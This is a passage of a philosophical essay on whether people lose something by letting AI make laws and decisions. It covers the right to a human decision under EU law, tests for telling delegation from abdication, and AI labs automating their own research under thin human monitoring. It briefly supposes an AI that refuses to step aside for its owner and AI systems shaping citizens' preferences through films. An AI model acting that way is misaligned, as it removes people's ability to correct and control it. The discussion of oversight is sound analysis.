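The political philosopher Anna Stilz offers a reason of the latter kind. She distinguishes people's interest as *takers* of institutions, who benefit from good laws and services, from their interest as *makers*, who want to see those institutions as their own work. Suppose both worlds have the same inheritance law, but in the handmade world citizens argued about it for years and passed it by a narrow vote, while in the given world an AI wrote it. As takers, people should be indifferent between the two worlds, but as makers they have lost something in the given world. Caring who made a law seems less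 strange than caring who made a vaccine, because a vaccine's purpose is separate from its making, while a law is partly a decision about how people will live together.

In a 2011 survey in Scotland, about two thirds of respondents said they would support independence if it made them £500 a year better off, but only about a fifth if it made them £500 a year worse off. Scots already elected representatives to parliaments in both Edinburgh and London, so they were choosing between more and less self-government, and their answers might have been very different if the alternative were none. Still, the survey is a reason not to assume that most people would accept a much worse life in order to rule themselves.

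### From one person's achievement to a civilisation's

Achievement mostly belongs to individuals and teams. The Apollo programme had 400,000 workers, about one in 9,000 of the people alive in 1969. Hundreds of millions of others watched the moon landing, and many felt that "we" had done it, although they had contributed nothing. If AI made all future discoveries, most people would still be spectators. Whether they could take the same pride in the work of AI successors depends partly on what connects them to those successors.

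Strogatz's example extends beyond a single achievement like the moon landing, because a tradition of inquiry gives each generation a part in work that none could finish. Ending that tradition could make the world worse even if no living person had planned to join in. But it would end only if people stopped taking part altogether, and understanding and teaching what AI discovers would preserve some of it.

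A civilisation loses contact with reality only if its members do, and they needn't lose it under AI rule, so this concern hardly applies to civilisation as a whole. The purposes that Bostrom thinks will survive belong mainly to individuals, families and communities. They are a good answer to the fear that everyone's life would be pointless, but they don't give humanity as a whole anything to do.

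Of the reasons for wanting people to bring about good outcomes themselves, self-determination applies most broadly, because only a group can have it. It also doesn't require people to be the best at anything. A country could let AI systems make all its scientific discoveries and still decide for itself how to tax inheritance or whether to build a telescope. So someone can welcome AI bringing about good outcomes in medicine and mathematics but reject it in politics, without believing that a cure is worth less because a machine found it.

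## Dignity and the right to a decision by a human

A country could write its own laws and still let AI systems apply them. Many people would object to this too, saying that a machine offends a person's dignity when it sends them to prison or stops their benefits. "Dignity" covers several complaints here, and some of them are really about bad machines or bureaucracy.

### Four complaints about one refusal

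Suppose Irena, a bus driver with chronic back pain, claims a disability allowance, and an AI system turns her down.

Irena might say that the system treated her as a data point. It looked at thirty figures, such as her age and number of hospital visits, and ignored a letter explaining that she can no longer pick up her daughter. Solove and Matsumi (2024), two legal scholars, argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be quantified, and that this changes the nature of the decision. A rushed human clerk may also ignore the letter. An AI system need not have this fault if it can read the letter and ask Irena about it. Better AI can therefore remove this complaint, provided its operator lets it use what it reads.

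Irena might also say that nobody gave her a hearing. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks hearings respect people's dignity because they treat a person as someone with a point of view, rather than as something to inspect, like a dilapidated house that officials may demolish. An AI could take Irena's evidence, answer her arguments and change its decision. That is enough if the purpose of a hearing is to let her correct mistakes and affect the result, but not if the purpose is for another human being to acknowledge her. Yet courts decide many appeals on paper, without the judge and the claimant meeting, and few people think this violates anyone's dignity.

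Better AI does less to address the complaint that the system can't answer for its decision or grasp what is at stake. Answering for a decision involves more than explaining it. A judge who ruins someone's life through carelessness may feel ashamed and lose the respect of colleagues, but it isn't clear that an AI has anything to lose. The benefits agency could answer for the AI by paying compensation, but the agency didn't make the decision itself. As for grasping what is at stake, Solove and Matsumi say that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms might never be able to handle. An AI might predict very accurately what another year without income would do to Irena's family, but whether it could understand this as a person does may depend on whether it is conscious, which nobody knows.

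The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make a version of this complaint that doesn't depend on consciousness. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should be liable to be judged under the same rules. A human official could injure her back next year and have to claim the allowance, but an AI never will, however able or kind it is. The objection also applies to some human judges, since a rich one will never need the allowance either.

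Finally, Irena might object that the system refused her because of a group statistic, that most bus drivers with similar scans are back at work within six months. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a well-known example of what seems wrong with this. Suppose 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 499 of them paid. If all we know about a man is that he was in the audience, there is a 50.1% chance that he didn't pay. Civil courts usually need only find that a claim is more likely than not to be true, but hardly anyone thinks a court should order him to pay the organisers.

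David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher suggest the problem is that the evidence against him would be the same if he had bought a ticket. His own conduct therefore has no influence on the verdict, as measured by the subtraction used earlier. Similarly, if the system refuses every driver with a scan like Irena's, how much pain she is in makes no difference. Evidence about Irena herself would fix this, and an AI can examine far more of it than a clerk can. But nobody, including her own doctor, can predict her recovery without relying on other people's cases. The complaint is therefore about relying on thin evidence, and it applies equally when people do so.

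### What a person in the EU can demand

The best-known legal protection against decisions by machines is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, links this right to human dignity because the right protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. The guide also explains that the Article is a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

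GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* sets out three exceptions. An organisation may leave a decision entirely to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person still has the right to have a human intervene after the machine has decided, to put their own point of view, and to contest the decision.

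An organisation might try to avoid the Article by having a machine produce a score and a human sign the letter. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit-scoring company (C-634/21). A lender had turned down an applicant after SCHUFA supplied a negative assessment. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would be less protected, because the lender can't explain the score and the scoring company wouldn't have to.

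Under guidance from European data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data, so routinely approving whatever the machine recommends isn't enough. In practice, human review often becomes a formality, and Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that people can provide the oversight such rules require.

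In February 2025, the Court ruled on what explanation people can demand (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. The Court said she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complicated formula isn't enough, but it may be enough to say how different data would have changed the outcome. Irena might then learn that one more specialist's report would have got her the allowance. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person can see.

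The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants, score credit, assess claims for public benefits or assist judges:

- Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist trusting them too readily, override their output and stop them.
- Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign the overseeing to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also tell people that such a system is helping to make decisions about them.
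- Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. It applies even if a human made the decision with the AI's help, so it covers cases that Article 22 doesn't.

A recital, which explains the Act but isn't binding, says that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain a human activity.

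People can't yet rely on most of this. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part on AI became law in July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the duties for systems like those above from August 2026 to December 2027, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act but covers the same list of systems, so people probably can't make much use of it before then.

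The other part of the package would have rewritten Article 22. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission wanted to replace the right with a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. A company could also have used the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. This change matters because a human could make nearly any decision of this kind, so the exception would almost never apply under a strict test of necessity. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal gave up the prohibition.

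The governments of the member states were also reluctant. Their first draft dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. In April 2026, a note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, kept the prohibition but put the looser contract test into a recital. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October, and Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February. Until the two agree, Article 22 stands unchanged. The UK inherited the Article when it left the EU but has since replaced it with four new ones, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. These allow most automated decisions as long as people can ask for a human to intervene.

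### Huq's argument for a well-calibrated machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq considers four justifications for such a right: human decisions are more accurate across the population, people have an interest in taking part and being given reasons, the state should reason properly about each individual, and machine decisions harm third parties. He concludes that none of them supports a general right. The first three fail because machines are more accurate at some tasks and less accurate at others, and human officials often give poor reasons or none.

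Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one. Such a decision comes from a system that performs well and respects due process, privacy and discrimination law. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes this as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

In *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, an essay for Psyche, Huq says people are entitled to a good instrument, which is different from a correct decision. He thinks individual appeals can increase the number of mistakes, for instance if most of the people who appeal are wealthy parents whose children deserved their low grades. Suppose an algorithm grades 10,000 pupils and gets 500 wrong. Parents appeal 1,000 grades, of which 50 were too low and 950 were correct. If teachers fix 40 of the low grades but wrongly raise 10%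 of the correct ones, they remove 40 mistakes and add 95, bringing the total to 555. Appeals would still reduce mistakes if teachers wrongly raised fewer than about 4% of the correct grades, so this is an argument for careful reviewers as much as for reviewing the whole system.

Irena could reply that she is the one without an allowance, and that hearing the system is right about most people doesn't help her. Huq can say that no procedure gets every case right and that this one gave her the best chance of a correct decision. That answer is reasonable only if she could have shown the system what was special about her case.

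Calibration also doesn't settle how mistakes should be distributed. A risk score is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the people it rates at 60% go on to reoffend. Suppose a court uses AI to label defendants as high or low risk in two districts, with 1,000 defendants in each. In both districts, 60% of the high-risk group and 20% of the low-risk group reoffend, so the labels are equally reliable. But 750 people get the high-risk label in the poorer district and only 250 in the richer one. Among people who would not have reoffended, 60% in the poorer district are labelled high risk (300 of 500), compared with 14% in the richer district (100 of 700).

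Many people would call this unfair, and better design can't remove it completely. If reoffending rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect, no score can be calibrated in both groups and also have the same rate of each kind of error in both. Human judges who estimate risk face the same limit. Huq includes discrimination law in his right, so he can demand some compromise, but somebody has to choose it, and the system's accuracy doesn't determine which one they should choose.

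His proposal also suits some decisions better than others. A lender can eventually check whether borrowers repaid their loans, but nothing that happens later will show whether six years was the right sentence for a burglary, because a sentence is partly a moral judgement about what the burglar did. Solove and Matsumi's point that automation changes the nature of a decision is most persuasive here. A court that asked only whether the burglar will reoffend might predict this accurately and still fail to do its job, because it would not have considered what he deserves.

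### How people rate human and machine judges

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which laypeople rated the fairness of legal proceedings. The proceedings varied in whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether there was a hearing, and how easy the decision was to interpret. Other things being equal, participants thought the human judge was fairer. But a hearing and an interpretable decision made the AI seem fairer, and in some circumstances participants rated it no lower than a human. The human judge's advantage also had more to do with how accurate and thorough participants expected the judge to be than with whether they expected the judge to understand the person's point of view. Better AI could therefore address most of what worried these participants.

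A follow-up, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026) by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, reported two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The decisions were made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who saw an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The last arrangement closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even if the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among some others.

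This is awkward for defenders of human review, because the participants were largely satisfied with a reviewer who barely looks, which the European guidance doesn't count as human involvement. Either they care about having a human formally in charge, or they assumed the human was doing more than the description said. If they assumed that, a token reviewer would make people trust a process that hadn't improved.

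These ratings don't show which procedure is actually fair. Participants judged cases on paper in which they had nothing at stake. People's views of who makes a fair judge can also be prejudiced; a century ago, many would have rated a woman as less fair than a man.

### Whether human judges deserve the preference

Defenders of machine judges point out how badly human judges can do. In a 2007 study of American asylum cases, Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. Applicants assigned to the first judge had a hearing before a human, but what they said there can't have made much difference.

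Human decisions are often inaccurate too. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared New York judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions and estimated that following the predictions could have reduced the number of defendants jailed by up to 42% without increasing missed court dates. This is an estimate because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, but only a serious error would eliminate a possible gain that large.

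Consistency alone doesn't make decisions fair, since a judge who refused every applicant would be perfectly consistent. If dozens of judges have different prejudices, some applicants will still get a fair one, whereas a single biased system would apply the same bias to every applicant. But one system is easier to test on thousands of invented cases, and to correct, than dozens of judges are.

This evidence is a good answer to three of Irena's complaints, because human officials also ignore letters, hold hearings that change nothing and rely on stereotypes. It doesn't answer the complaint that an AI will never have to live under the rules it applies. But that would be a foolish reason for an asylum seeker to choose the judge who refuses 95% of applicants over an AI that examined her case carefully. If this complaint gives people a right to a human judge, they should be free to waive it, as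 Article 22 allows them to do by consenting.

### From judging people to governing them

Suppose people in version two of the stewardship case gained the right to a decision by a human. Every defendant and every benefit claimant could insist on a human judge, while the AI systems kept setting budgets and writing the statutes that the judges applied. No one could complain that a machine had judged them, but people would have no more control over public affairs than before. Conversely, a self-governing country could vote to let AI decide every court case. Article 22 wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because national law can authorise automated decisions if it provides safeguards.

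The right also concerns decisions about particular people, and a health budget isn't about anyone in particular. The US Supreme Court made this distinction in 1915, in a case about Colorado's decision to raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. A property owner complained of having had no hearing. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that when a rule applies to more than a few people, giving everyone a direct voice in it is impractical. He said that people are protected instead by the power they have, directly or remotely, over those who make the rule.

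AI weakens the practical part of Holmes's argument, since an AI government could discuss the health budget with every citizen individually. It might also give each of them reasons they could follow, as some theories of legitimate government require. But those conversations would affect the budget only as far as the AI systems allowed.

The idea that judges should be subject to their own rules does apply to lawmakers. Members of a human parliament pay the taxes they set and grow old under the pension laws they pass, and AI systems do neither. We want lawmakers to live under their own laws partly because it discourages bad ones, but bad laws aren't a concern in the stewardship case. That leaves the thought that people who make rules should share in the life those rules govern. This is a reason to want human lawmakers, but not obviously a stronger one than it was in the asylum seeker's case.

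Holmes's other point matters more. He thought it acceptable to pass general laws without giving people a hearing because they had power over the lawmakers. In version two, people lack that power, so this justification does not apply.

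## When handing over decisions is delegation and when it is abdication

People in version two might lack power over their lawmakers because an earlier electorate gave it up in a fair vote. A defender of that vote could argue as follows:

1. People exercise their agency when they choose freely.
2. The voters freely chose to hand power to the AI systems.
3. So the handover was an exercise of agency and can't have been a loss of it.

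Voters who hand over their decisions exercise their power, but they can also lose it by doing so, just as a man who spends all his savings on a boat exercises his buying power and then has none. Their consent is a better answer to the complaint that somebody wronged them, since a surgeon doesn't wrong a patient who agrees to an amputation, even though the patient loses a leg.

### Mill, Rousseau and Ulysses

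In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that the law should leave people alone in whatever concerns only themselves, but he defends treating a contract to sell oneself into slavery as void. He gives two reasons. The first is that we respect a man's choices to protect his liberty, and a man who sells himself "abdicates his liberty". The second is that a person's choice is evidence that what he chooses is at least endurable to him. Someone who stays in a job he could leave provides that evidence every day, while a slave provides it only when he sells himself.

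One objection to the reason about liberty is that people want freedom for other purposes too. For example, a father might sell himself to pay for his daughter's medicine. The reason about evidence is stronger, but it loses some force in the stewardship case, where we already know that people are healthy and enjoy their lives. It still applies to goals such as closing a fishery to save penguins, because a vote held fifty years ago is poor evidence of what people want now.

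Mill thought hardly any agreements, except those about money, should be impossible to back out of. He accepted that someone who backs out may owe something to people who relied on him, so a handover of decisions can be revocable even if revoking it leaves a person with obligations to others.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau set a similar limit for whole peoples. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he argued that a people can hand over its power but not its will. It can agree with what a ruler wants today, but it can't commit itself to wanting whatever he wants tomorrow. Rousseau even objected to letting elected representatives make laws, and said the English were free only while they were voting. Few people would now go that far, but his distinction is useful. A country that tells an AI to shorten the wait for surgery hands over only the means, but it hands over the ends too if it lets the AI decide what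 its health service is for.

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses gives up control to get what he wants. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He can't revoke this order while the song lasts, but the crew are carrying out his own plan, and they untie him once the ship has passed the island.

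So people can delegate a decision even if they can't take it back at every moment. Someone might argue that humanity needs to bind itself in a similar way, because voters are tempted by wars and debts. That could justify giving an AI certain decisions for a fixed term, but in version two the handover is permanent.

### Five tests

These cases suggest five tests for telling delegation from abdication. Suppose a town lets an outside company or AI system run its waterworks.

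| Test | The town passes if | It can fail, with its legal rights intact, if |
|---|---|---|
| Informed authorisation | councillors understood what they were handing over | they relied on a summary that the operator wrote |
| Limited scope | the operator only treats and pumps water | the operator ends up deciding where people can build, because it chooses which houses to connect |
| Ability to monitor | the town can check the water itself | the only laboratory belongs to the operator |
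| Practical ability to revoke | the town could cancel the contract and still have running water | cancelling would cost more than the town's yearly budget |
| Competence to take over | enough people in the town can run the plant | the last engineer retired ten years ago |

The ability to revoke matters most, because it lets a town correct a badly informed decision or a contract that covers too much. But it depends on the ability to monitor and on competence. Councillors won't know they should cancel if they can't tell that the water is bad, and they won't dare to cancel if nobody else can run the plant.

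*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates how much influence people have now from their chance of avoiding a permanent loss of influence. Ulysses tied to the mast has almost no influence but an excellent chance of getting it back. A town that still sets its own water prices, but whose engineers are all about to retire, has influence now but might lose it permanently. The paper adds that people can keep meaningful influence without supervising every action or understanding every component, as long as they can challenge decisions and change the arrangements. How much work AI does is therefore a poor guide to whether people have abdicated.

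### An independent central bank

The British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997, and Parliament put this into law the following year. One reason was to guard against temptation, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. A government that sets interest rates itself is tempted to cut them before an election, even if this causes inflation later.

The arrangement does well on all five tests. Parliament debated it. The government still sets the inflation target, and the Bank decides only how to reach it. The Bank publishes its committee's votes, and its governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor, the finance minister, whenever inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. In extreme circumstances the Treasury can give the Bank orders for a limited period, and Parliament could repeal the law. Many economists outside the Bank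 know how to set an interest rate.

Monitoring is the weakest point, because a change in interest rates can take around two years to have its full effect, which makes it hard to tell a bad decision from bad luck. When British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, critics blamed the Bank of England, which mostly blamed the war in Ukraine and the pandemic.

The European Central Bank's power is harder to revoke, because changing its mandate takes an amendment to the EU treaties, which every member state must ratify. Europeans have the right to take back control of interest rates, but a single member state, however small, could block them.

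### AI companies and AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. 智东西's *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), a Chinese report on that document, says that by May 2026 Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its systems, up from less than 10% before February 2025.

The company's managers knowingly authorised this, but the public did not authorise it and would share the consequences if people lost control of the resulting systems.

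The scope is still limited but growing fast. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track the change. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but did none of the work fully autonomously. The measurement itself relied partly on AI, because a separate Claude model rated how automated each task was.

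People directly check very little of what the AI agents do. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Another monitor flags around 100,000 records a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. Tax inspectors also audit only a few returns, so this isn't necessarily a failure, but it works only if the automated monitors pick out the right cases.

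Outsiders have even less information. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

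Engineers can probably still do the work themselves, because they wrote nearly all the code until early 2025 and can't have forgotten how. But 智东西 reports that Anthropic expects people's work to shrink towards reviewing code, and reviewers then to become the bottleneck. New engineers who have only ever reviewed code may not be able to take over writing it from AI.

Any company could legally stop using AI for research tomorrow, but competition makes this hard in practice. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of AI companies, says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

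*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to make future models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress (Reuters, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). So at least one company can still interrupt the process, though it has done so only briefly so far.

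Critics think the waits are too short. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop but offers to slow from 90 to 85 km/h. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

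Even a waiting period that barely delayed AI could be useful, because people could examine each model before it helped build the next. But if the wait ended after 14 days regardless of what the examiners found, it would improve monitoring without giving anyone the power to revoke. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block the training or internal use of dangerous models. Together, the two measures would come much closer to delegation than the waiting period alone.

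### Consent under competitive pressure

Suppose two AI companies are racing for a winner-take-all market, and one of them is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. Delaying its work by two weeks lowers its chance of winning from 50% to about 42%, and delaying by two months lowers it to about 17%. This may help explain why a company would recommend a delay of 60 to 90 days for everyone but adopt only 14 days by itself.

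The company's decision to hurry is voluntary in that nobody forces it to compete, and its hurry adds to the pressure on its rival, so it is responsible for what it does. But by Mill's reasoning, its choice shows only that it prefers hurrying to waiting alone. It might much prefer that both companies waited, as the employees' statement suggests many people in the industry would. So when companies hand over research under this kind of pressure, that is only weak evidence that they want the result, and no evidence that anyone else does.

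### Whether many small choices add up to consent

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described how Ithaca, a town in New York State, lost its passenger trains. People tended to drive or fly in good weather and take the train in bad weather, so the railway didn't sell enough tickets to survive. Travellers chose how to make each journey, but nobody asked them whether the town should keep a service that could run in the snow. Many might have paid a little to save it.

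A woman who lets an AI fill in her tax return hasn't agreed to live in a country where no human understands tax law. If nearly everyone does the same, the country may end up that way. For people to consent to the overall result, somebody would have to ask them about it, for example in a referendum.

However, people seldom consent to how their society turns out. Nobody voted to make English the main language of science, and few cities held a vote on becoming dependent on cars. If lack of consent made an outcome illegitimate, we would have to reject most of how societies are arranged. Whether people can change an outcome once they see it matters more than whether they agreed to it. Seoul, for example, began demolishing an elevated motorway in 2003 and restored the stream underneath it. A gradual handover to AI is much easier to defend if people can still undo it, even if they never agreed to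 it as a whole.

### Whether one generation may bind the next

Rousseau said that even if a man could give himself away, he couldn't give away his children. Thomas Jefferson went further in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He calculated from mortality tables that a generation lasts about 19 years, and concluded that every law and constitution should expire then. Madison replied that later generations also inherit the benefits of earlier ones' work, and that laws that kept expiring would cause chaos. He thought people could consent to old laws tacitly, by leaving them in force.

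Madison's answer works only if people are able to repeal the laws, so in version two a later generation's silence means nothing.

Some permanent limits are easier to justify. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy. This binds later generations but protects their ability to govern themselves, whereas version two takes that ability away.

If every later generation would agree to version two when asked, because it lives so well, letting them vote would have almost no downside. Taking away the vote makes a difference only if some generation would refuse, and a defender of version two can't then appeal to that generation's consent. He would have to argue that its welfare matters more than its refusal.

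### Letting a loyal AI decide everything

Some people argue that if an AI is truly loyal, its owner does better by letting it make every decision than by taking its advice. Suppose the owner of a shipping company has an AI that negotiates 400 contracts a day. Checking each one for ten minutes would take her almost 67 hours a day. She would also reject some good contracts by mistake, and faster rivals would take her customers. If she lets the AI decide, she still receives the profits and chooses what to do with them.

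One objection is that companies that insist on keeping people in charge will lose to those that don't. Defenders reply that a loyal AI can compete as hard as any other while still letting its owner decide how the gains are finally used, so keeping control puts her at very little disadvantage. That is plausible if she has to establish the AI's loyalty only once. If she has to check it again with each new model, each check slows her down, and less careful rivals keep gaining on her.

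By the five tests, she has delegated rather than abdicated if she can follow what the AI is doing, dismiss it and find another way to run the company, even if she hardly ever makes a decision herself. The argument does not show that she should give up the power to dismiss it. An AI that refused to step aside because it thought she was making a mistake might serve her interests, but it would no longer be loyal in the sense the argument needs.

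The argument is also less convincing outside business. People often discover what they want by making choices and living with them. If an AI chose a young man's career, home and friends to suit his wishes at twenty, he might never develop the wishes he would otherwise have had at forty. A loyal AI could allow for this by choosing his insurance but leaving him to choose his career, with advice if he asks.

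## Contentment as evidence, and preferences that adapt to lost power

That young man might well be happy at forty with the life his AI chose for him. Suppose people in version two of the stewardship case feel the same way about their government, and nine out of ten report that they are satisfied and don't miss having a say. It would be odd to ignore them, since they know better than anyone what their lives are like.

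What people say about their satisfaction is evidence mainly about whether they are worse off, since people can be wronged and still be happy with the result. The strength of that evidence depends on what people would say if they had lost something important. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a woman has lost something important, and she then says she is satisfied. If 90% of people without such a loss would say so, but only 30% of people with one, her answer should lower the chance to 25%. But if people get used to such losses, so that 80% of those with one would also say they were satisfied, the chance should fall only to 47%.

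### The fox who decided the grapes were sour

In an old fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster uses the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to ask why satisfying people's wants should be the standard of justice if people adjust their wants to what they can get. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his preference can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls a preference that forms this way an *adaptive preference*.

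The grapes may have been sour, but the fox's opinion isn't evidence either way, because he would have reached it whatever they tasted like. Similarly, if people in version two stopped caring about self-government because they couldn't have it, neither their indifference nor the way it arose shows whether self-government was valuable.

Sen, whose concern was poverty, pointed out that someone who is hungry, homeless and ill can still be fairly happy after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies" (quoted by Ingrid Robeyns in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*). This is one reason he doesn't measure well-being by happiness or satisfied desires.

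Nussbaum gives examples from India in *Women and Human Development*. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage, which she thought was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma did heavier work than the men at a brick kiln for less pay, and didn't protest because she saw no prospect of change. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently hadn't felt angry about this, or thought of themselves as malnourished, until a government programme encouraged them to question their conditions. Afterwards they demanded clean water and electricity from the local government, and they wouldn't have chosen to go back.

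These examples are persuasive because hardly anyone doubts that clean water is good for people. People in version two have clean water but lack political control, and whether political control is good for them is the question in dispute. So the examples give us reason to distrust contentment as evidence, but they don't show that contented people under AI rule are missing anything.

The philosopher Serene Khader's definition has the same problem. She counts a preference as adaptive only if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and the person might give it up in better conditions. By this definition, people in version two have adaptive preferences only if having a say in government is part of basic flourishing.

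Khader also warns against dismissing what deprived people say. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she describes three mistakes outsiders make. They may think someone prefers a bad situation when she is only making the best of it, as Jayamma perhaps was. They may overlook a trade-off, as when a woman risks HIV because refusing her husband could leave her without his income and in physical danger. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. Khader's remedy is to work out with the people concerned what a good life would be for them and what stands in its way.

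Researchers disagree about how common adaptation is. Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's study of people born in Britain in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. Robeyns also cites David Clark, who thinks the evidence gives the adaptation argument only limited support.

### Four ways to stop minding

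Suppose four people in version two tell a pollster that they don't mind having no say over the health budget. They may have reached this view in very different ways.

| Process | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation | Marta campaigned for years to bring back elections, failed, and now says they were always pointless | Offer her a vote and see whether she wants it |
| Ignorance of alternatives | Joel was born after the handover and has never heard of citizens voting on a budget | Show him how it worked, ideally by introducing him to people who do it |
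| Deliberate shaping by others | Dana grew up on films that the AI systems designed to make elections look ridiculous | Tell her this and see whether she has other reasons for her view |
| Reasonable adjustment | Samir misses voting but has decided to put his energy into coaching football | Ask him why he changed, and see whether his view passes the other tests |

Marta's test is the hardest to run, because in version two nobody can give her a vote that counts. A pollster could ask whether she would want one if it were possible, but a "no" wouldn't show that her preference hadn't adapted. The fox would also say that he wouldn't eat the grapes if he could reach them. In version one, people could hold a real vote and see who turned up.

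Joel's test is close to what happened in Andhra Pradesh. Nussbaum also quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable seller who made videos with a group of self-employed women in Ahmedabad. Datania says poor women who watched videos of health workers like themselves concluded they could learn to do the job too. Facts about an alternative may not be enough if people can't imagine themselves living that way.

Dana's case is the kind Lukes had in mind when he argued that power includes shaping what people want. Her test comes from *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn 2011). Colburn thinks an influence undermines autonomy if it could explain a preference only while the person is unaware of it. In one of his examples, a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. A woman who learns why she wants ice cream may find other reasons to want it or may reject the desire, but she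 can't go on wanting it purely because of the hidden frames. But people who spent their childhoods under such an influence may be very good at finding other reasons, so it would also help to compare Dana with people who never saw the films.

Colburn's account explains why Samir is different from the fox. Samir can say openly that he took up coaching because he had no vote, but the fox couldn't go on thinking the grapes are sour if he admitted that he thinks so only because they are out of reach. Elster calls what Samir did character planning, and notes that people who do it usually come to value what they have more, whereas people with adaptive preferences think less of what they can't have. This difference is only a rough guide, and most people are probably a mixture of Marta and Samir.

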